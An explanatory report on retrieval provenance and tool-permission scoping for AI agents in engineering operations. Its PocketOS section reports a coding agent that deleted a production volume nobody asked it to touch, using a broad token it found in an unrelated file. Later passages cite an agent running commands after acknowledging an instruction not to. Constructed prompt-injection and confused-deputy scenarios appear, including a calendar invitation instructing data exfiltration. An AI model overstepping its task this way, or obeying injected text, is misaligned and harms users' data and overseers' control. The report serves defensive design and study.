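# Retrieval provenance and tool-permission scoping in generative AI systems for engineering and operations

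## How these systems retrieve information and act through tools

A generative AI system for engineering and operations uses a large language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received) to help the people who run computer systems or industrial plant. Unlike a plain chatbot, it looks up information in the organisation's own runbooks (written procedures for known problems), tickets (records of faults and requests) and logs, and it calls tools, which are functions in other software. Some tools only read a measurement, while others restart a service or change a configuration.

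Each ability has its own control. Retrieval provenance records which source, version and passage reached the model, who could write it, and who had the right to read it. Tool-permission scoping limits what each tool may do, to which targets, with which values and for how long. Both apply when the software runs a tool.

In incident response, an on-call engineer asks why a service is failing, and the system gathers metrics, recent changes and the matching runbook before it suggests or carries out a fix. For infrastructure changes, it might draft a configuration, add capacity or remove unused storage. Maintenance advice may not need any tool that makes changes. For example, a technician asks about a vibration reading on a pump, the system finds the manual and past work orders, and the technician does the repair. The risk is greater if the same system gains write access to operational technology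 (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment, because a tool call could then move a valve.

### One request from question to result

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A company runs billing, login and catalogue services in two environments: staging, where engineers try out changes, and production, which customers use. Each environment runs one copy of each service to begin with and has two storage volumes, making six running services and four volumes in all. The company's operations assistant can search runbooks and tickets, read metrics, restart a service, scale a service (change how many copies of it run) and delete a storage volume. One morning the billing service in staging stops answering, and the engineer responsible for it approves one task, which is to restart that service in staging. This approval sets the approved scope, meaning the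 operations, targets, argument values and time window that a responsible person has authorised for a task.

Suppose an engineer asks the system to check the runbook and restart a service. Before the model produces anything, ordinary software searches the document store. Usually, this software has already split the documents into passages and computed an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then computes an embedding for the request and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest, often alongside a keyword search. Giving a language model these passages before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Because closeness reflects only similarity of subject, a superseded runbook can match the request as closely as the current one, and so can a ticket comment from someone outside the company.

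Suppose the search returns the runbook page on billing restarts and two old tickets. The application then combines the company's standing instructions, the engineer's request, the retrieved passages and a description of every available tool into one long text, the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's software inserts the tool descriptions into the system message, the part of the prompt that carries standing instructions.

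The same guide describes the next steps as a loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model may respond with a tool call, which is a structured request that other software executes. Here, the call would name the restart tool and give two arguments, billing and staging. The application runs the code and sends the output back to the model along with all the earlier messages. The model then either gives a final answer or makes another call. The model never restarts anything itself, so the application can refuse any call.

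Each tool has a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts, but a call can match the schema and still be wrong. If the schema for the restart tool allowed only staging and production as environments, a call that named the wrong one would still pass. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Here, the application could set the environment in its own code and leave the model to name only the service. OpenAI offers this advice as a way to make calls more reliable, but it also limits what a mistaken call can do.

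*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a loop in which a model acts for a person by calling tools repeatedly until the task is done. An agent here is the model in that loop plus the software around it. The output of a metrics query or a log search enters the prompt just as the runbook did, so a provenance record that covers the document store but not tool outputs will omit much of the model's input.

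### The Model Context Protocol

A company could write the connection between its assistant and each tool by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced this open standard in 2024. The MCP project's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that the person uses. It holds the conversation, handles the user's authorisation decisions and enforces security policy. Clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server. A server is a program that offers tools or documents. In the invented company, the assistant would be the host, with perhaps one server for runbooks and tickets, another for metrics and a third for the tools that restart, scale and delete.

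By design, the servers do not receive the whole conversation and cannot inspect one another. This protects confidentiality but makes it harder for a server to assess whether a request is appropriate. When the third server receives an instruction to restart billing in staging, it can check the credential and the arguments, but it does not receive the ticket that led the model to send the instruction.

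Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a client requests a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema, and then calls one by name. The list may change, and a server may limit it to the tools that the caller's authorisation permits. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. Servers must validate inputs and apply access controls. Clients must treat a server's notes on how its tools behave as untrusted unless they trust the server, so they cannot rely on an untrusted server's note that a tool is harmless.

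The current revision, dated July 2026, made the protocol stateless, so that every request carries all the information needed to process it. It also moved the tool name into the header of the web request. The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a gateway, a checkpoint that network traffic passes through, can now authorise a call without opening the message. That would be enough for the invented company to block volume deletion. Restarts in staging and production share a tool name, so the gateway could distinguish them only if the server's developer had also marked the environment argument for copying into a header, which the specification allows.

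Because the protocol is open, researchers can count the tools developers are building. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 tools that developers published on public MCP servers between November 2024 and February 2026. It sorts them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over that period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

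Stein infers use from downloads and cannot observe whether anyone called a tool after downloading it. The data also exclude private servers inside companies, and the "software-related" class is wide enough to include both a file editor and a restart command. The shift from reading to acting looks solid, but the share that belongs to operations work is unknown. A more direct sign of operations use comes from Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software. Its director of AI strategy reported in the July announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. This is a vendor's own figure, and it concerns reading data, which is less consequential than acting.

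### Credentials and borrowed authority

When the assistant's software restarts a service, the service's control system receives the credential sent with the request, but not the engineer's approval. The credential may be a static key, which works for whoever holds it, or a token that a user's login has delegated to the application with a stated list of permissions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that even a delegated token's permission to read files does not specify which files the task concerns or that access should end with the task. They therefore distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which decides whether that caller may take a particular action at that moment. The effective permission is what matters for the invented company, meaning what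 the credential actually allows, whatever its name or documentation suggests.

Researchers who study agents borrow most of the vocabulary that security engineers already had for these problems. A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority someone can grant, limit and audit. Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The rule is at least workable for a phone app, because a developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues show why it is harder to apply to agents. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment that the job is done on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it no other access to the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before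 the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes, and by then the agent's context already contains text from the page, which a stranger may have written. Surapani and colleagues add that the rule applies at several levels, from the tools shown to a model to the amount of data a tool returns.

A program can also misuse its privileges when it holds exactly the ones its owner intended. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone who lacks them induces to use them on his behalf. The operations assistant could become one, since it can delete volumes and it reads tickets from people who are not allowed to delete them. The likely means is prompt injection, in which the model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. An attacker needs access only to something the assistant will read, not to the assistant itself.

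An assistant cannot ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because some documents, such as runbooks, consist of instructions and are retrieved so that they can be followed. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point more generally. An agent asked to summarise an issue may notice that it depends on another and summarise both. The agent has adjusted its task because of something it read, and the user is probably glad that it did. They distinguish this from an attack by the provenance of the input that triggered the change and the scope of the change, neither of which can be determined from the wording.

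Some component has to make that judgement and enforce it. A policy enforcement point is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that becomes an action only after this check.

### Who passed on authority, and where the content came from

Surapani and colleagues describe what the check should examine by arranging the parties to a tool call in a five-layer principal hierarchy. The right-hand column shows where the invented company fits in this hierarchy.

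| Layer | Principal | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human user, the source of legitimate authority | The engineer who approves the restart |
| 1 | The organisation that deploys the agent, chooses its tools and issues its credentials | The company |
| 2 | The main agent, which plans the task and selects tools | The operations assistant |
| 3 | Sub-agents that take over parts of the task | None so far |
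| 4 | Tool endpoints, the systems that carry out operations | Ticket store, metrics system, service controls |

Two graphs describe these layers. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In a well-formed system, authority only narrows as it is passed down, so the assistant is allowed to do less than the engineer, and a sub-agent would be allowed to do less still. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow, from the standing instructions, request, retrieved passages and tool outputs to the resulting calls. Layer 4 belongs to both graphs because the assistant needs permission to query the ticket store, which is also a source of text that outsiders can write.

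The two graphs have to agree at each tool call. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, time and session, and evidence of provenance. They offer this description as a shared vocabulary and claim no formal semantics for it. They illustrate the check with a constructed example in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. Without needing to recognise the instruction as malicious, the enforcement point refuses both calls because they fall outside the delegated scope, which was to read the calendar, and because their arguments derive from untrusted content.

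The case is a weaker argument for keeping both graphs than it looks, because the first ground alone would have been enough for either refusal. The need for both is clearer when one check passes and the other fails. Suppose that in the billing restart, the retrieved runbook is genuine and current, and covers production outages as well as staging ones. The model misreads it and calls for a restart in production. The provenance is sound, so only a comparison with what the engineer approved will stop the call.

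A model might request the approved restart and then repeat the request every minute because a comment on an old ticket recommends doing so until the error clears. Each request matches the approved operation, target and arguments. If the approval set no limit on the number of restarts, the delegation graph gives no reason to refuse, but the provenance graph traces the repetition to a comment that anyone with a ticket account could have written. An approval for a single restart would also have caught this, but people who write approvals do not foresee everything, and the survey finds no mechanism that fully limits the combined effect of a series of individually permitted actions.

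The delegation graph is easier to obtain than the provenance graph. Delegation leaves traces in systems that companies already run, such as login records and permission lists, though these seldom link back to the task. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents' provenance information unfavourably with that of the web, where a browser usually loads a script from an explicit address over an encrypted connection and can apply rules based on that address. An instruction inside a retrieved passage has no such address unless the retrieval software recorded one and the application kept it.

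## Why unscoped tool access is a recognised risk

In the invented company, the engineer has approved one restart in staging, but the assistant that will carry it out can also delete storage volumes. An assistant has unscoped tool access when neither the task, the environment nor the requester's rights limit what it can do with its tools. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small American software company, temporarily lost its production database because an agent found and used a credential with far broader permissions than its task required.

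### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its production data with Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. Most public information about the agent's behaviour comes from a long X post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, on 25 April, the day after the deletion.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the company's staging environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a Railway API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the agent used it in a single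 request to delete the volume, which held the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The backups attached to the volume disappeared too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while drivers were arriving to collect cars. He had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still did not know whether Railway could recover anything.

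Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that the restoration took about 30 minutes once Cooper became involved. A few days after the deletion, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two first-hand accounts agree about the delete request but differ on much of what surrounds it.

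| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Routine work in staging, until the credentials did not match | Fixing something unrelated to the database |
| Location of the token | A file unrelated to the task | The user's machine |
| Reach of the token | Every operation, because Railway had no narrower kind | Everything in the account, the widest of several available scopes |
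| Handling of the request | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate, although the dashboard gave 48 hours to undo the same action |
| Backups | On the same volume, and gone with it | Also off-site; the request made backups look unavailable |
| Final state of the data | Three months missing (he wrote before the recovery) | All recovered |

Crane is the only first-hand source on what the agent did before the request reached Railway, and Railway is the only one on how its API and off-site backups worked. Press reports are less reliable than either. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from recent months, and The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported that significant gaps remained. Both reports are consistent with Crane's first post but omit Railway's restoration. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026),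 a follow-up, describes the data as restored "apparently in full". This later version is more credible because the two companies agree on it despite having quarrelled in public, though it still rests on their word. Some of the reports also get simpler facts wrong. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's own product, and The Indian Express calls PocketOS a car rental business.

### What caused the damage

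The deletion began with a mistake by the model. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the action, because the model produced it by continuing a conversation that already contained the deletion and Crane's question. It is better evidence that the agent had rules to follow. The rule it quoted against destructive actions names commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code, so deleting a volume through a web API fell outside the rule's literal wording. Another of the company's rules seems to have forbidden guessing. Controlled tests are needed to measure how reliably models follow such rules.

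The agent's wrong guess led to a deletion because its token gave such broad access. If the token had covered only domain changes, Railway would have refused the request. If it had covered only staging, the agent could not have reached the production volume. Crane writes that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token had full authority, but he seems to be wrong. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. These limits restrict where a token works, whereas Crane wanted a token restricted to one kind of operation. Of the options that Abdelwahab lists, only the one for third-party apps has granular permissions. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice of scope obvious, so Crane seems to be right that nothing warned him that his token had full authority.

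Railway's API then deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts depend on the API to act on authenticated requests in this way. A person who deleted the same volume through the dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the decision. Railway has since extended this delay to deletions through the API. The delay would not have stopped the agent from making the request, and the database might still have gone offline, but Crane could have reversed the deletion himself.

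How long the trouble lasted depended on where the backups were stored. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway kept separate copies off-site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, and these appear to have saved the data, but Crane did not know about them and could not restore from them. For more than 30 hours, he was in the same position as someone with no recent backup. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well.

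Better backups and a delayed delete would have reduced the damage. Only a better model or a token with narrower permissions would have prevented the mistake, and the token was the one PocketOS and Railway could have been sure of changing beforehand.

### OWASP's "Excessive Agency"

Security practitioners had identified this weakness before the PocketOS case. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of the main risks in software, calls it excessive agency. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions to follow from an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, regardless of why the model produced it. Such an output could result from a prompt injection or from the model inventing a fact. The PocketOS case fits this definition, although no attacker has been reported. OWASP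 traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes, and all three were present in the PocketOS case.

Excessive functionality means that an agent has access to functions its work does not require. OWASP's examples include a tool for reading documents that can also delete them, a tool that developers tested and forgot to remove, and a tool meant to run one command that can run any command. The last is closest to the PocketOS case. The agent could search files and compose and send web requests, so it did not need a dedicated tool to delete volumes. Anyone reviewing its tools beforehand would have found a general ability to run commands but no mention of Railway.

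This is also a reason for caution about the MCP server, which Railway promotes as one remedy. The server offers agents a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and users choose which projects an agent may reach. Abdelwahab writes that an agent therefore cannot "go rogue", but the agent in April used the raw API with a token it found on a disk. Any agent that can run commands could do the same if it can access a token with broad permissions, however carefully Railway designs the server.

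A tool has excessive permissions when it holds rights in another system that it does not need. OWASP describes a tool that should only read from a database but logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. It also describes a tool that serves one user but logs in with an account that can open every user's files. At PocketOS, the token carried the excessive permissions. OWASP recommends carrying out each action with the rights of the user who asked for it, which would prevent the second kind of failure. This would have done little for Crane, because he had created the token himself and, as the company's founder, presumably had the right to delete its volumes. OWASP also recommends granting only the minimum privileges necessary, which would have helped because the task in staging needed far fewer rights than Crane had.

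Excessive autonomy means that nothing independent of the model checks a high-impact action before it happens. Cursor did not ask for approval, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. OWASP suggests human approval for such actions, and advises developers to have the receiving system authorise every request rather than leave the decision to the model. Crane reached a similar view after the deletion, writing that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or confirming by SMS or email. Typing the name would not meet his requirement, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can probably type its name.

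OWASP separates these preventive steps from logging and rate-limiting tool use, which only limit the damage. Neither would have helped PocketOS much. Rate limits are useful against an agent that sends a thousand emails, but this agent needed only one request.

Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models to third in the 2026 edition. SC Media reports the new rank, and Invicti, which sells security testing software, describes the move as the biggest climb on the list. On OWASP's own site, the new rank appears in an announcement (OWASP, 2026) that quotes Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity.

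### The joint guidance of May 2026

Governments have reached a similar conclusion. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories.

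Privilege risks come first, and the agencies state that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system, for example by checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the stored result afterwards. Behaviour risks arise when an agent acts in ways its developers did not intend, such as turning off security updates because its goal is to keep a server running without interruption. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, through which one error can spread. Accountability risks arise when it is hard to establish which component caused an action, and why.

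The agencies illustrate each category with a constructed scenario, which shows how a failure could unfold but not how often it does. In the scenario for privilege risks, an organisation has an agent manage procurement approvals and deal with vendors. To avoid friction, it grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on this one's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the use of all the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a confused deputy.

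The agencies illustrate behaviour risks with an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write to the file system on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but they explain that the agent deleted the logs because its permissions allowed it to, regardless of who asked. A model that detected something odd in the request might have refused, but limiting write access to the files that a patch changes would have protected the logs either way.

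The PocketOS case is simpler than these scenarios. It involved no attacker, compromised tool or second agent, and a single mistake by the model was enough to cause the damage. Defences that address only malicious input would not have stopped it.

The agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and should never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' own observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and with their detailed instructions for high-impact actions, which include prior human approval. The advice can be read as temporary, since the agencies link their caution to the immaturity of current security practices, evaluation methods and standards. For industrial plant, they refer readers to separate guidance on operational technology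 from December 2025.

The advice also depends on what counts as a low-risk task. PocketOS gave its agent routine work in staging, which most engineers would have considered low-risk, but the agent went beyond that task when it searched for a token. The agencies anticipate this problem and recommend ensuring that an agent approved for low-risk tasks cannot move on to riskier activities by itself. An organisation that follows this recommendation has to examine what the agent's credentials can reach as well as what the task requires. By that standard, the invented company's restart in staging would be low-risk only if the assistant could not delete a production volume while performing it.

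### Why misuse looks legitimate in the logs

In the procurement scenario, the logs appear legitimate, which delays detection. A log entry typically records which identity made a request, what it asked for, when, and whether the system accepted it. When the compromised agent approves a fraudulent payment, it uses a genuine credential and has permission to approve payments, so the entry has the same form as one for a proper payment. Software that searches for unusual activity also struggles to detect the fraud, because operators tune it to the agent's normal behaviour, which includes approving payments.

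In Railway's account of a real instance, Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the delete request just as it would have one from a developer's command line or an automated deployment script. The token identified an account with the right to delete the volume, but not whether a person, a script or an agent was using it. Crane found out within minutes because his product had stopped working, a signal he would not have had from an altered contract or a copied customer list.

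The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, so that logs can distinguish an agent's actions from an employee's. This is an improvement on a shared token, but it does not establish whether an action was within scope. Suppose the invented company's assistant has its own identity and restarts billing in production by mistake. The log would show that the assistant restarted billing in production, when it did so, and that the restart succeeded. The log would show the same if an engineer had approved a production restart that morning. To tell the two cases apart, someone needs a record of the approval that they can compare with the log.

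In the patching scenario, the misuse also destroys part of the record. The agencies therefore advise organisations to prevent agents from writing to logs and to require human review before any log records are deleted. Even complete logs may not be enough to trace an error when several agents share a task. In the agencies' accountability scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents, each working within a limited scope, together produce a wrong payment, and investigators cannot easily tell from the scattered records which decision was at fault.

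### How often it happens

No reliable figure exists for how often agents misuse excessive access. Calculating one would require knowing how many agents can change production systems, how many calls they make, and how many of those calls cause harm, including unnoticed harm. The closest public data on the first two are Stein's counts of tools on public MCP servers, which measure downloads rather than agents or calls.

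Incident databases collect what the press has already covered. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS deletion from news reports and mentions the recovery. The entry in the OECD's own monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that still refers to "significant data loss". Combining the two databases would count the event twice, with different outcomes. Such databases are useful for finding cases to study, but their totals partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

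Vendors make more confident claims with less evidence. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point hints that many more such incidents are quietly happening in companies around the world, but he gives no number. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the database software company Prisma, Madden (2026) writes that agents "keep wiping production databases" and promotes a product designed to prevent it. Both may be right, but both companies sell protection against the problem, and neither claim comes with evidence an outsider could check.

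The Information reported an earlier case similar to the PocketOS deletion, in which a service from the coding company Replit deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission. Crane lists several complaints about Cursor, including one in which an agent acknowledged an instruction not to run anything and then ran further commands. He assembled the list while in dispute with the company, partly from posts on its user forum. These few cases show that the failure can happen to ordinary customers with a leading model and written rules, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is for a particular company.

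Excessive agency's third place in OWASP's ranking shows that practitioners consider the risk serious, but the ranking does not measure frequency. The 2026 edition was the first for which OWASP compared its community vote with a large collection of recorded incidents, and the two sometimes diverged. Prompt injection ranked first, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved it. Accounts of the comparison conflict on excessive agency. Bargury names it as the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly, whereas Invicti reports full agreement only for the disclosure of sensitive information.

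The number of public cases could also be misleadingly low. The PocketOS incident became widely known because the company's founder, believing his data might be gone for good, wrote a post that drew more than 6.8 million views. A company that restores a deleted volume from its own backup within the hour has little reason to make the incident public.

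## Inspecting retrieval provenance

Inspecting retrieval provenance means tracing an answer or tool call back to the text that the model received before producing it. In the invented company, the inspector could be the engineer, puzzled by a suggestion, or an auditor months later. Both need a record that software made at the time, because documents, access rights and the search index all change. The assistant's own explanation can't replace that record, because it would be newly generated text, like the "confession" of Crane's agent.

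The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend logging what information an agent retrieved and requiring the agent to show where key parts of its response came from. They do not list the fields of such a record, but tracing a runbook page from the system where people edit it to the prompt reveals most of them.

### From the document store to the prompt

| Stage | What the software does | What to record |
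|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Copies the document from the system where people edit it | Source address, version, author, time, content hash, who can edit it, who can read it |
| Splitting | Cuts the copy into passages | Parent version, position within it, hash of the passage |
| Indexing | Adds each passage to the search index | Embedding model, time added, time removed |
| Retrieval | Searches the index | Query as sent, person asking, that person's access rights at that moment, passages found |
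| Ranking | Orders the passages and discards the lowest | Rank of every passage, including the discarded ones |
| Prompt | Gives the remaining passages to the model | Exact text supplied, its order, model version |

A content hash is a short string that software computes from a text. Any change to the text produces a different string, so anyone who has the old hash can check whether the document has changed. The provenance record needs separate fields for the author and the people with editing rights. An operations engineer may have written a runbook page, but if every contractor can edit it, the engineer's name doesn't reliably identify who chose the current wording. For tickets, the record needs an author for each comment, since staff and customers can write in the same ticket.

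Splitting a document into passages can change its meaning. If a heading that limits a command to staging falls in one passage and the command falls in the next, the model may receive the command without the limit. Software may also add text to the passages. In an experiment on citations, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues cut Wikipedia pages into passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and put the page title at the start of each (*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, 2024). A link to the original page would not show exactly what their model received.

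The search query also needs its own field, because the model may write it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the models' search queries had fewer than about 15. The models often sent several queries and took some of the new terms from earlier search results. An inspector who has only the user's question therefore cannot repeat the search, and may miss that one retrieved page led the system to the next.

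Ranking can take two steps. Wallat and colleagues retrieved 30 passages with a keyword search, reordered them with a second model and gave the top five to the answering model. The other 25 still belong in the record because they help show whether the right document was retrieved but ranked too low, or was missed at an earlier stage.

The passages supplied to a model may differ from the ones retrieved. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested a set-up in which a model first summarised the passages to about a sixth of their length. An error introduced by such a summary would not appear in the source. In another set-up, the model searched while answering, and the software removed each passage from the prompt after the model's next step. A list of everything retrieved in that session would include passages that were no longer in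 the prompt when the model wrote a particular sentence.

### The W3C vocabulary

Several programs write parts of this record, so they need common terms. *PROV-DM* (2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides them. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity. This sense of "agent" is wider than the usual one in AI and covers the engineer and the company as well as the assistant.

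In PROV, an entity has fixed aspects, so two versions of a runbook are two entities, and the later one is a revision of the earlier. A record that names only "the billing runbook" does not identify a specific text to check. A passage derives from a particular version, and a ticket comment is attributed to the person who wrote it. The assistant's writing is an activity that uses the supplied passages and generates the answer. The assistant acts on behalf of the engineer, who retains some responsibility for the outcome under PROV's definition of delegation.

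PROV also allows a record to have its own provenance. A named set of provenance statements, called a bundle, is itself an entity, so an inspector can ask who produced the record and when. If the assistant writes its own retrieval record, the inspector has to trust the system under inspection. It is better for the retrieval software to write the record to a place that the assistant cannot edit.

The W3C's PROV standard distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. In the W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the activity used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. PROV requires usage for a derivation but does not treat it as sufficient, and it does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another. A retrieval record documents usage, so it can show that a passage never reached the prompt and could not have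 affected the answer through it, but not that a passage in the prompt made any difference.

### The billing restart

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant how to restart billing in staging. It answers that she can restart the service at any time and should repeat the restart until the error clears, citing the runbook for both statements. The application supplied the three highest-ranked passages. The table shows the records for two of them and for one passage that ranked too low to be supplied. It omits the other supplied passage, an old staff ticket.

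| Field | Runbook, version 7 | Ticket comment | Runbook, version 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Operations team | A customer | Operations team |
| Who can edit or add text | Operations engineers | Anyone with a ticket account | Operations engineers |
| Latest version when the search ran | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Hash against the stored original | Match | Match | Match |
| Engineer's right to read it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
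| Rank | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Supplied to the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text | Restart billing in staging at any time. | Keep restarting every minute until the error clears. | Restart billing in staging only after the nightly data import. |

For each supplied passage, an inspector needs to check whether the source is authorised for the purpose, whether the passage is current and unaltered, whether the user may read it, and whether it supports the claim that cites it.

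The company has authorised its runbooks, but not customers' comments, as a source of procedures. A customer's comment may still be the best available evidence of what went wrong on their screen. Whether a source is suitable depends on what the assistant takes from it, so a list of approved document stores is too coarse a test.

The record also helps explain why the assistant used version 7, which is out of date. Version 9 was in the index, at rank 6, so ingestion had worked. However, nobody had removed the version 7 passages when the new version arrived. The company needs to delete superseded passages or exclude them from the search, because indexing version 9 again would leave the old passages in place.

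The matching hash shows that version 7 is a genuine copy of what the operations team once published, but not that the advice was ever right. The check depends on where the company keeps the hash, since someone who can change both the document and the stored hash can make them match again.

The engineer is allowed to read all three passages, so the remaining check is whether they support the answer. Version 7 supports the statement that she can restart billing at any time. It does not mention repeating the restart, so the citation for that advice is wrong. The customer's comment contains the advice and is probably its source, but the record does not prove this, because a model could also have learned general advice like "try again" in training.

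A check on the approved scope would allow the assistant's first restart even during the nightly import. If a person or program had compared the versions before the restart, the provenance record could have shown the approver that the action she was about to approve was correct but badly timed.

### Document-level access checks

Deciding who may read a passage was easy here, but the same ticket store might hold security reports that only a few people may open. The search software normally needs an account that can read everything in order to index it. If the software also uses that account to answer everyone's questions, without a further check, it becomes a confused deputy for reading. The agencies' example is a calendar bot that can access all meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Surapani and colleagues therefore count data retrieval as a tool call that needs authorisation.

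The permission check has to come before a passage enters the prompt, because after that only the model's behaviour keeps restricted text out of the answer. Software can search everything and then discard what the user may not read, but if it retrieves only the top five results and all are restricted, the user gets nothing, even when a permitted passage ranked sixth. It can instead restrict the search from the start, which usually means keeping a copy of the access rights in the index. An engineer who left the security team on Monday could then keep retrieving its reports until the copy is updated. The agencies warn of the same problem with stored permissions for tools. A reasonable compromise is to narrow the search with the copied rights and then check the few remaining passages against the original system.

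The record should contain the result and time of this permission check. An auditor needs to know whether the engineer had the right to read a report when the search ran, and her rights may have changed since. The check covers only the person who asked, so if the assistant posts its answer in a company-wide channel, a restricted passage may reach people whose rights nobody checked.

### Whether the citation supports the claim

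In the billing example, a person could compare two sentences with one short passage. Researchers have tried to automate this comparison for long answers and many documents. Gao and colleagues built ALCE, a benchmark of 3,000 questions from three existing collections. A system has to find passages, write an answer and cite passages for each statement. A separate classifier then checks whether the cited passages together imply the statement. Citation recall is the share of statements that pass this check. Citation precision falls when a system adds irrelevant citations, which do not support the statement by themselves and can be removed without affecting whether the other citations support it.

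On ambiguous factual questions, the ChatGPT model of early 2023 reached 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision when given five passages, and GPT-4 reached 68.5% and 75.6%. On "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum, about half of each model's answers lacked full support. These models are now obsolete, but researchers kept using the benchmark. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports recall and precision of 58% to 63% for two later open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral-8x22B.

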